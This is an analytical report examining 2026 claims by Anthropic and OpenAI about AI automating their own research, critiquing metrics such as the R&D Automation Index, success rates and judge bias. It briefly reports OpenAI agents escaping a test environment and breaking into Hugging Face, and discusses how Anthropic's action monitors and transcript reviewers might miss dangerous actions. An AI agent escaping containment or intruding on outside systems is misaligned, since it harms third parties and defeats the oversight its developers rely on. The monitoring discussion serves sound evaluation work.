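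Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the project, describes two harder tests. In the first, the best method also worked on maths, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well on coding, with 0.47. The second-best method made the coding results worse. The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. The best method may therefore never have been tested at production scale. The team suspects that the failure was partly its own fault, because it had tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences.

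By June, Anthropic was saying that this result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models," which understates the result, since there was no measurable gain. It also wrote that the only meaningful role humans had played was setting the direction. That role mattered a great deal, because when people did not give each agent a different starting direction, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. People had also chosen the problem, which Anthropic described as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score.

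The production test matters most for RSI, because a method that helps only a small Qwen model does not speed up work on the next Claude. The project is still impressive within its limits, and Anthropic released the code and data. It is the only internal result in the June essay that outsiders can rerun.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

The session success rate and the next-step comparison both rely on a Claude model to judge Claude. Several studies have found that model judges favour models related to them, although not every judge does.

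A judge model's bias toward its own family is hard to measure, because that family's answers may get high ratings simply for being good. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore held the judged model fixed and changed the judge. Four families of open models compared each other's answers 9,312 times. Every family's answers did better with a judge from that family than with the other judges, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. The effect did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human ratings of the answers. Much of it seems to come from familiarity, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily.

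Awuni and colleagues did not test Claude, and the models they tested were fairly small and old. *Play Favorites* (2025) did test Claude, and reports that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found self-preference in all of them, with a relatively strong preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

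Newer Claude models may be fairer judges of Claude's work. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested whether Claude rates a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. *The Quiet Bundling* found that Opus 4.6 did not grade code higher when it was labelled as Claude's. But both tests changed only the label. If familiarity causes the bias, a judge can favour Claude's writing without knowing who wrote it, and these tests would not detect that.

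Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check the judge, and the result is somewhat reassuring, because a judge that always favored Claude would not have picked the humans 80% of the time. But this check could easily miss a smaller bias. If the bias were as large as the average that Awuni and colleagues found, Mythos Preview's 64% would fall to about 57%. That is only an illustration, because their study compared models with other models, not with people.

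Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem for the session success rate. If the Claude agent and the Claude judge are prone to the same error, the judge will approve the agent's mistake. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later Anthropic document, raises a similar worry about evaluators from the same model family. Using another company's model as a second judge would reduce the risk. The June essay mentions no such check, though Anthropic has used one before. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts as a check on the Claude graders.

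### Weighing the report

The strongest reason to take the essay seriously is that Anthropic published results that weaken its own case. A company interested only in hype probably would not have tested its models on moments when the researchers did well, or would not have reported the 20% figure. The essay also contains previously unreleased internal data, and its caveats are specific enough for a careful reader to correct some of the headline figures.

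Except for the weak-to-strong project, Anthropic released no raw data that would let anyone repeat the calculations. Readers can't see the 129 moments, the judge's instructions or the sessions it rated. Anthropic also chose which measures to publish, most of them probably after seeing the results, and it had obvious reasons to want impressive results. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company had filed confidential paperwork for its share offering the week before the report. Scientific American asked Anthropic about the criticism that it overstates what its systems can do, and got no answer.

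Even someone who distrusts Anthropic should probably accept that Claude now does much of the company's engineering and has improved at it quickly. The evidence that Claude has good research judgement is much weaker. None of the measures shows what share of Anthropic's research Claude does. The company took up that question in September with its R&D Automation Index.

### The caveats in the press

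Only some coverage of the 8x figure included Anthropic's warning about it. The Decoder repeated the warning, as did HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Nolan and Scientific American gave the figure without the warning. LB.ua's *Anthropic закликав скоординовано сповільнити розвиток ШІ через ризики його самовдосконалення* (2026) told Ukrainian readers that engineers' productivity had risen eightfold, the inference Anthropic had warned against. Anthropic is partly to blame, because the report's introduction uses the 8x figure as its leading example and the warning comes much later.

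News coverage left out more of the caveats on research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described the 129 moments as "difficult junctures" without saying that Anthropic had picked them because the human had gone wrong. The Decoder explained this, but neither outlet mentioned that Claude was the judge or that models won only about 20% of the time against strong choices. The Decoder and HotHardware both compared Claude's 52x with the human's 4x but omitted the footnote on how much the multiple depends on the starting code.

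The Next Web also reported that agents had recovered 97% of the gap and people 23%, but left out the failure at production scale. The Decoder had put that failure in the headline of its article on the original study, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But in June, its headline used the leaders' 90% estimate instead of the 80% that Anthropic had measured. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), which included an interview with Clark, gave only his conclusion that AI progress is going to speed up, without the figures or the caveats.

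## OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met a goal it set the previous autumn, to have an "automated research intern" by September. Setting a target in advance prevents a company from choosing whichever measure came out best afterwards, but only if the target is precise, and OpenAI's was vague at first.

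### What OpenAI promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Altman thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The intern was meant to significantly accelerate human research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI's written version of the goal said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety* records the company's warning that it might be "completely wrong" about the dates. None of these descriptions specified how long the intern's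 tasks would be or how often it should succeed.

The task length came later. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. In September, OpenAI defined it as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction," including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

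OpenAI set the length of the tasks at least five months before it announced success, which counts in its favor. But the condition that the tasks be well-defined, which makes the goal easier, seems to have first appeared with the result. The September definition also doesn't mention significantly accelerating research or the number of GPUs.

A bigger problem is that the definition still has no success rate, so a system that finishes one three-day task in twenty meets it, just like one that finishes nineteen. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. With that much freedom and a public deadline, OpenAI would probably have announced success whether its system was barely capable or highly capable, so the announcement alone is weak evidence, and the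 data published with it are more useful.

### Inputs, activity and results

| What OpenAI measured | What it reported in September | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use by the median researcher | Over $600 a day | Input |
| Agents' working time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Input |
| Agent output by phase of research | Higher in every category than in January | Activity |
| Experiments per active experimenter | A record in August | Activity |
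| Requests to a human help channel | Falling | Indirect sign of results |
| Success on delegated tasks | Generally higher in July than in January | Result |

The dollar figure is the value of the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. OpenAI sets those prices, so if its researchers switched to a model that cost twice as much per token (a fragment of a word), the figure would double without the agents doing any more work. Use also varies widely between researchers, and the one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day.

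Working time can even fall as agents improve. If a new model does in one hour what used to take two, the number of agent-workdays halves for the same work. The change in working habits is still remarkable, because before June the agents' total working time was below that of the human staff.

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, using a classification by Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. According to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, Epoch AI further divides a laboratory's work into more than 60 tasks. In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting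 and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But tokens are a poor measure of planning, because an agent's one-sentence recommendation to drop a line of research can save a month of work, while routine debugging may fill thousands of lines. Agents could therefore gain a good deal of influence over decisions before it showed up in these data.

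OpenAI has tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. It notes that the increase in this number coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its available compute grew significantly over the same period. If a researcher who had compute for 10 experiments a month now has compute for 20 of the same size, the count can double without help from agents. Experiments per unit of compute would be a better measure, though running many small, pointless experiments would raise that number too.

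The most persuasive of the simple measures may be the number of posts in the help channel, where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Posts have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues for help just to improve a chart, and they would presumably have returned to the channel if the agents' answers had been useless. Better documentation or more stable infrastructure could explain part of the decline. The measure also covers only troubleshooting, which is very different from coming up with good ideas for experiments.

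### Do the success rates support "a few days"?

Of OpenAI's data, the success rates bear most directly on the intern claim. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines other agents' work, to judge whether those agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

That exclusion is reasonable, but it probably raises the success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks. Agents succeed on 36 of the 60 with clear outcomes and on 10 of the 40 vaguer ones. The measured rate is 60%, but the rate across all 100 is 46%. The intern definition covers only well-defined tasks, so OpenAI could fairly reply that these are the right ones to count. But much research isn't well-defined, and the result wouldn't apply to it.

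Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But the amount of help matters, and a count of interventions doesn't measure it. Telling an agent to carry on takes a researcher a few seconds, whereas spotting that it has misunderstood the experiment may require most of the expertise the task called for.

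OpenAI published success rates for unaided work on 18 November in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks take at most one working day, while "a few days" means perhaps 24 hours of work.

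We can make a rough guess at the rate for such tasks. From the shorter group to the longer one, the typical task length doubles (from about 3 hours to about 6) and the success rate falls to 35 ÷ 46, or about 76% of its previous value. Another two doublings lead to 24 hours, so if the pattern continues,

success rate at 24 hours ≈ 35% × 0.76² ≈ 20%.

A more pessimistic method treats a 24-hour task as four independent 6-hour tasks that must all succeed, which gives 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%. That is probably too low, since an agent that handles the first part of a project well is likely to be suited to the rest. Both estimates are for October, when the agents were probably better than at the time of the announcement.

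The claim is therefore believable in a weak sense. Agents at OpenAI could probably finish some tasks of a few days, usually with a person stepping in. The published figures don't support the stronger claim that a researcher can hand over a three-day task and expect it to be finished, which is what the word "intern" suggests.

The improvement over time is also less certain than it looks because the mix of tasks changed, as The Rundown AI notes. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, reports that by October agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but at only 25% of the work of writing code for inference systems, which run finished models. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code. If the share of monitoring rises from 20% to 50%,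 overall success rises from about 36% to 52%, even if the agents get no better at either. Something like this seems to have happened, because monitoring and technical help were among the categories that had grown most in the September data. But researchers were also delegating more ambitious work, which lowers the measured success rate. I would be surprised if the agents hadn't improved, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the doubling comes from their improvement.

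### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

The September post also contains figures that OpenAI could easily have left out. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July and restored it with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further because the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

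In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages are enough to work out roughly how large the two groups were. Let A be the Astra-class allocation before the new restrictions and B the allocation to all other models. Then

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A.

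Astra-class models' share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. OpenAI says the pattern is "consistent with substitution" and that researchers described finding other uses for the compute.

This finding is awkward for OpenAI, which had presented its restrictions as evidence of restraint. If OpenAI had only wanted credit, it could have published the 59.2% alone. A company is unlikely to invent a finding that makes its own safety measure look like less of a sacrifice, so this one deserves more trust than the intern announcement. The finding still partly serves OpenAI's interests, because it reassures investors that safety restrictions leave most of the research running and can be used to argue that restricting one model achieves little.

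The figure suggests that pausing only the most capable model may barely reduce a company's total research, although work on weaker models is presumably worth less to the company. The speed of the switch also suggests that compute was scarce enough at OpenAI to limit the research gains from faster coding. If researchers had already had all the GPUs they could use, many of the freed ones would have sat idle.

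### From agent use to faster progress

OpenAI said in September that it expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in its agent use, as Amdahl's law predicts. It called its measurements preliminary and said that they cover most, but not all, use of coding agents. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. It concluded that the data fit a common impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but it gave no number for the acceleration.

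The November report came closer to one. According to iXBT, OpenAI's own version of the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index, shows its models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Agent use grew by a far larger factor. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that agents' working time rose elevenfold between May and October, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

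The 1.2 figure doesn't properly measure acceleration, because it compares OpenAI's slope with someone else's and the two periods overlap. Heavy agent use also only began in mid-2026, so a slope that starts in August 2025 mostly reflects earlier work and could hide a recent jump. But the index so far doesn't show progress on the scale that the usage figures might suggest.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 research staff and asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. This is a better question than asking staff how many times faster they are, because they have to compare the agents with something whose value they know. If 60% of a team with the agents produces as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply output per person by about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6). The compute answer implies a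 multiplier of about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). These conversions assume that output is proportional to headcount or compute, and the answers may measure only the advantage over older agents. Both multipliers are still far below the 4x and 12x that Anthropic's staff reported.

In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than have a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae. That suggests "intern" is too modest a label. In interviews, however, staff complained of sloppy output that needs close checking and said that agents lack research taste. They credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, one pretraining researcher credited Codex with key insights, while those working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people. These accounts rely on a few employees' memories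 of who thought of what, but they are more direct evidence about RSI than any token count.

### How outsiders received the data

Some readers were unimpressed by the September post. Gear Live noted that its evidence was mostly about spending, and the developer Simon Willison (2026, in *Research acceleration*) joked that RSI had become OpenAI's "new AGI".

 

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes OpenAI's success rates as evidence that agents do much worse on real research than forecasts imply.

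Others valued OpenAI's openness more than its claim. OpenAI said that it wanted to encourage a norm of public disclosure, and it supports a legal duty to track progress toward RSI. Later in November it released more sensitive information, the perplexity of its base models, which are models before any later training. Perplexity is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed comparing developers by this measure and acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's values gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!", and a METR employee, who, writing in a personal capacity, called the company's recent data amazingly valuable to the public.

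Perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. The improvement is a result rather than an input, and thezvi thinks it should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. He points out that perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining, which he considers at least half of what matters, and that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on.

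No outside assessor appears to have checked the intern claim by December 2026. The nearest thing to a public test was in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released manuscripts produced by an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Proofs are easier to check than most AI research, but OpenAI could allow a similar test of its intern by publishing a random sample of the multi-day tasks it delegated, with the agents' results and a record of every human intervention.

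## Anthropic's index of how much research its AI leads

On 17 September 2026, eleven days after OpenAI announced its research intern, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. The estimate, called the R&D Automation Index, appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

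OpenAI's figures mostly counted how much its agents worked. Anthropic tried to measure how much people still direct the work, which is closer to what matters for RSI but harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as leading the research.

### The automation scale

Anthropic took its definition of "leads" from Epoch AI. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) had proposed rating how far AI automates each task in AI research. The scale has six levels, which Anthropic labels AL0 to AL5.

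| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
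| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

These definitions are more credible than OpenAI's definition of an intern because an outside group set them before Anthropic had a result to announce. But Epoch AI called its own ratings "quite subjective" and hoped others would develop better ways to assign them.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is especially unclear. At AL3, a researcher who wants to know whether a new filter for training data improves a model might ask Claude to write the filter, check the code herself, ask for a training run and then ask for a chart of the results. At AL4, she would ask Claude to find out whether the filter helps and read its report two days later. The same model could work either way, so part of any rise in the index may come from staff trusting Claude with bigger requests. That would change how the company works, but it would not mean that Claude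 had become more capable.

The boundary would also be easy to exploit. If a government limited the share of research that AI may lead, a company could make researchers approve every intermediate step. Much of the work would then count as AL3 instead of AL4, though little else about it would change.

The absence of any work at AL5 also depends partly on how the level is defined. Epoch AI's definition allows "little or no human involvement." Mint describes AL5 in Anthropic's index as requiring the AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. An agent that restarts crashed training runs overnight, with a person checking on it once a week, might reach AL5 by Epoch AI's definition but not by the stricter one.

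### From work records to a percentage

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It then sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, including 378 at the finest level with about 40 sampled tasks each on average. Claude investigated how the company does each kind of work and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

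The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the result. Even if only the 378 categories count as independent observations, the margin of error on the 26% figure is less than 5 percentage points. Flaws in the method could easily cause larger errors.

One possible source is the weighting of the categories, which IT之家 does not explain. If all 378 counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them. Suppose a laboratory does ten kinds of work and Claude leads three: fixing bugs, monitoring training runs and drawing charts. These three might make up 60% of all tasks, because they are small and frequent, but only 20% of staff time. The laboratory could then correctly report that Claude leads 30%, 60% or 20% of its research, depending on whether it weights by kind of work, number of tasks or staff time.

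Staff time and the number of tasks are both imperfect weights. Current staff time understates the work that Claude has taken over, as it does in Amdahl's formula. Counting tasks overstates it, because agents make small tasks so easy that people ask for many more of them. The choice of sources may also push the result up, because agents leave written traces of nearly everything they do, while two researchers who agree over lunch to drop a project may leave none.

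Comparing the index with earlier months is even harder. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chart begins in August 2025, but the sampled tasks come from July 2026. Rating one fixed list of tasks at different dates prevents changes in the mix of work from moving the index, whereas such changes could move OpenAI's success rates. However, a list from July 2026 leaves out work that had disappeared by then and includes work that hardly existed a year earlier. It is unclear what level an evaluator should give a task for a month when nobody did it.

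Old records may also contain little about how people used AI at the time. An evaluator might assign a low level to a project from last winter simply because nobody wrote down that Claude had helped. The rise since February would then look steeper than it was. Anthropic could test this by drawing a separate sample from February's records and asking the people who did the work how they did it. Some will have forgotten the details, but they would probably remember whether they had handed over a whole task.

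Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI models used as judges sometimes favour output from their own model family, and here Claude both gathers the evidence and rates it. If the investigating Claude misses the hour that a researcher spent rescuing a failed run, the evaluating Claude may rate the task without that information. IT之家 mentions no comparison with human ratings. A random sample of only 200 tasks, rated by people who hadn't seen Claude's answers, would estimate the share at AL4 to within about 6 percentage points.

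### How a steady rise can look like a leap

Even if all of Anthropic's ratings are correct, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months does not show that automation sped up, because the share of work above a cut-off can jump while automation increases steadily.

In an invented example, each piece of work has a degree of automation that can take any value, and it reaches a level only when it passes the whole number. Work at 3.7 is therefore still at AL3. The degrees follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation 0.5, so

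share at AL4 or above = 1 − Φ((4 − μ) ÷ 0.5),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The mean starts at 2.8 and rises twice by the same amount, 0.88.

| Mean degree of automation | AL3 or above | AL4 or above | AL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 34% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 3.68 | 91% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 4.56 | over 99% | 87% | 19% |

At first, most of the curve lies well below 4, so a rise in the mean moves only the thin tail past it. Later, the same rise moves the thick middle past it. If the mean rises evenly over six months, the share at AL4 or above gains about 1 percentage point in the first month and almost 9 in the sixth. A reader who saw only that share would conclude that automation was accelerating sharply. Another six months at the same pace would bring the share to 87%. It could then gain at most 13 more points, so progress would seem to stall even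 if the mean kept rising steadily.

The middle row resembles Anthropic's August results only because this example uses numbers that fit them. Many other curves would fit too, including some in which automation accelerated. To tell these curves apart, outsiders would need the share at every level for every month, and preferably the ratings of individual categories. The share at AL5 may also jump suddenly without any change of pace, as it does in the example, where it goes from almost nothing to a fifth of all work.

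There is still a good argument for watching the AL4 cut-off. At AL3 a person has to stay with the task and give the next instruction, but at AL4 they can hand it over and do something else, so one researcher can run several projects at once. Reaching AL4 may therefore matter more than an equal improvement below it.

How much more depends on how closely people supervise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. In response, staff have built tools to help them monitor the agents. If supervisors approve work they haven't had time to read, a task can count as AL4 when in practice it is close to AL5. An evaluator working from written records would see the approval but might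 not see how little attention went into it.

### Why leading tasks is not the same as advancing research

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the index as the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index contains no measurement of speed. Suppose Claude leads tasks that used to take 26% of a laboratory's time, collaborates on tasks that took another 64%, and contributes nothing to the remaining 10%. If the tasks that Claude leads become 10 times as fast and the collaborative ones twice as fast, Amdahl's law gives

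overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10) ≈ 2.2.

If all the tasks take as long as before, perhaps because most of the time is spent waiting for training runs, the overall speed-up is 1. Claude leads 26% of the work in both cases. Even with an overall speed-up of 2.2, Anthropic's models might not improve 2.2 times as fast.

AI can also change the index by creating work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a fairly useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. In one of Anthropic's own examples, from April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic presented the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened. If a laboratory where people lead all 100 tasks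 adds 35 tasks of this kind, all led by Claude, then Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people are doing the same work as before.

Some tasks also matter far more than others. Suppose a laboratory has 20 research ideas, two of which will work, and enough computing power to test five. If it chose at random, it would find an average of 0.5 working ideas. A researcher with good judgement might find one, doubling the results. If choosing ideas were one of 30 tasks and Claude led the other 29, the laboratory would score about 97% on an equally weighted index, even though people still made the decision that accounted for half of its success.

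Anthropic had anticipated this objection in June, arguing that big new ideas are rare, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that "much of what advances the frontier is automatable." In the example, if testing took so few resources that the laboratory could try all 20 ideas, it would find both good ones without any judgement. This reply is strong where experiments are small, but weaker where each test takes a large share of a company's chips. The disagreement is largely about how much AI progress depends on large experiments, and the index cannot be used to settle that. Ratings by category would at least show whether Claude's 26% includes any of the work of choosing which ideas to test.

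### Can other companies reproduce the index?

Anthropic maintains that any frontier developer could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it, according to Campbell. Other developers could follow the same steps, since they keep work records, have capable models and can read Epoch AI's scale. But their numbers might not be comparable, because each would sample its own records, draw up its own categories and probably use its own model as the judge. In the bell-curve example, a judge that rated the same work a quarter of a level lower would put 13% of it at AL4 or above instead of 26%. IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls the system a prototype and lists common methods and independent verification as unsolved problems for comparisons between laboratories.

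OpenAI and Anthropic have already diverged in this way. Epoch AI hoped that its task list would give companies a common vocabulary, and both companies drew on the proposal in the same month. But OpenAI used its six phases of research to sort agents' tokens, while Anthropic used its automation levels with 378 categories of Anthropic's own, so their results can't be compared.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued in November for perplexity as a common standard. Two companies could calculate it on the same unseen text without using a model as a judge. It would show how well a model predicts text, but not whether people or AI did the work of building the model, so it can't replace an automation index. It could, however, show whether models improve faster as the index rises.

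No other developer seems to have published a version of the index, and no outside group seems to have published a check of Anthropic's. The nearest outside work is METR's November assessment, which examined a different quantity, acceleration. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor metrics like the index. To check it properly, they would need to draw their own sample of tasks and speak to the people who did the work. Reading Claude's reasons for its ratings would not be enough, because a wrong rating can come with a plausible explanation.

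Mint reports that Anthropic also plans to publish the figures regularly, which would make later editions more credible than the first. Anthropic could decide whether to launch the index after seeing the first figures, but once it has promised updates, it cannot quietly drop the index after a disappointing month. It could still change the categories, the weights or the judge, so each edition should also include the new figure calculated with the old method.

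### Agents, blocked actions and safety compute

The other figures in Anthropic's post are hard to interpret without knowing what they are fractions of. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Wilmers and colleagues report that "interactive" agents worked six hours that month for every hour worked by an employee. Running around the clock, 30,000 agents would work about 5 million hours a week. For that to be six times the employees' hours, Anthropic would need about 21,000 people working 40 hours each, which seems far too many. The two figures probably cover different kinds of agents, so an outsider who combined them would reach badly wrong conclusions.

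An online monitor checks every action on the platform before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Most of what an agent does is harmless, such as opening a file, so one would expect a low rate even from a monitor that missed most dangerous actions. The rate also doesn't show how many of the 21,000 were false alarms. An auditor could plant known dangerous actions among the normal ones and count how many the monitor stops. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which some 50 reach a person. AI therefore dismisses about 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and people would have to check a sample of these to find out how often it is wrong.

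Anthropic reported that 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety research, or 12% if only AI-driven R&D counts. It calls these estimates conservative. According to IT之家, they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers. Ghaffary nevertheless described them as the share of Anthropic's computing resources that went toward "safety monitoring," although they measure safety research as a share of R&D compute. The figures also cover only one week. If safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100 and a new training run adds 50 units, the safety share falls to 4% even though safety research uses as much compute as before. An auditor would need the absolute amounts over several months, and would have to check which projects Anthropic had labelled as safety.

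## How Anthropic judged itself against its own threshold

One of Anthropic's safety commitments depends on how fast its models improve, though none depends on the share of research that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as roughly a doubling. Between February and October 2026, Anthropic published several judgements that bear on whether it had reached that point.

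### What the threshold says

The version in force since 8 July 2026 gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is dramatic acceleration, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares this with both "the rate we'd expect" and the fastest extended rate it has observed "in the absence of significant AI contributions". A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations.
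- It must be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A footnote explains what "double" means. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows 3 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double the rate achieves an 81-fold scaleup in one year, not an 18-fold one. In general,

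acceleration = log(this year's scaleup) ÷ log(a normal year's scaleup).

By this formula, a year with an 18-fold scaleup is an acceleration of only about 1.3.

According to the same footnote, this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. The February version, which was less clear, referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that readers could take this to mean a doubling of productivity. The company ruled out that reading on 2 April. Anthropic chose the more sensible interpretation, but it did so after seeing the results of a small staff survey in which the median respondent reported being twice as productive with AI. Under the rejected reading, that result would have put the company at the threshold.

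The policy does not say how long the doubled rate must last. The three-generation rule applies only to the earlier rate, and because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic could meet the threshold before a full year of fast progress has passed. A single lucky jump probably would not count, since the trend must also point to further acceleration.

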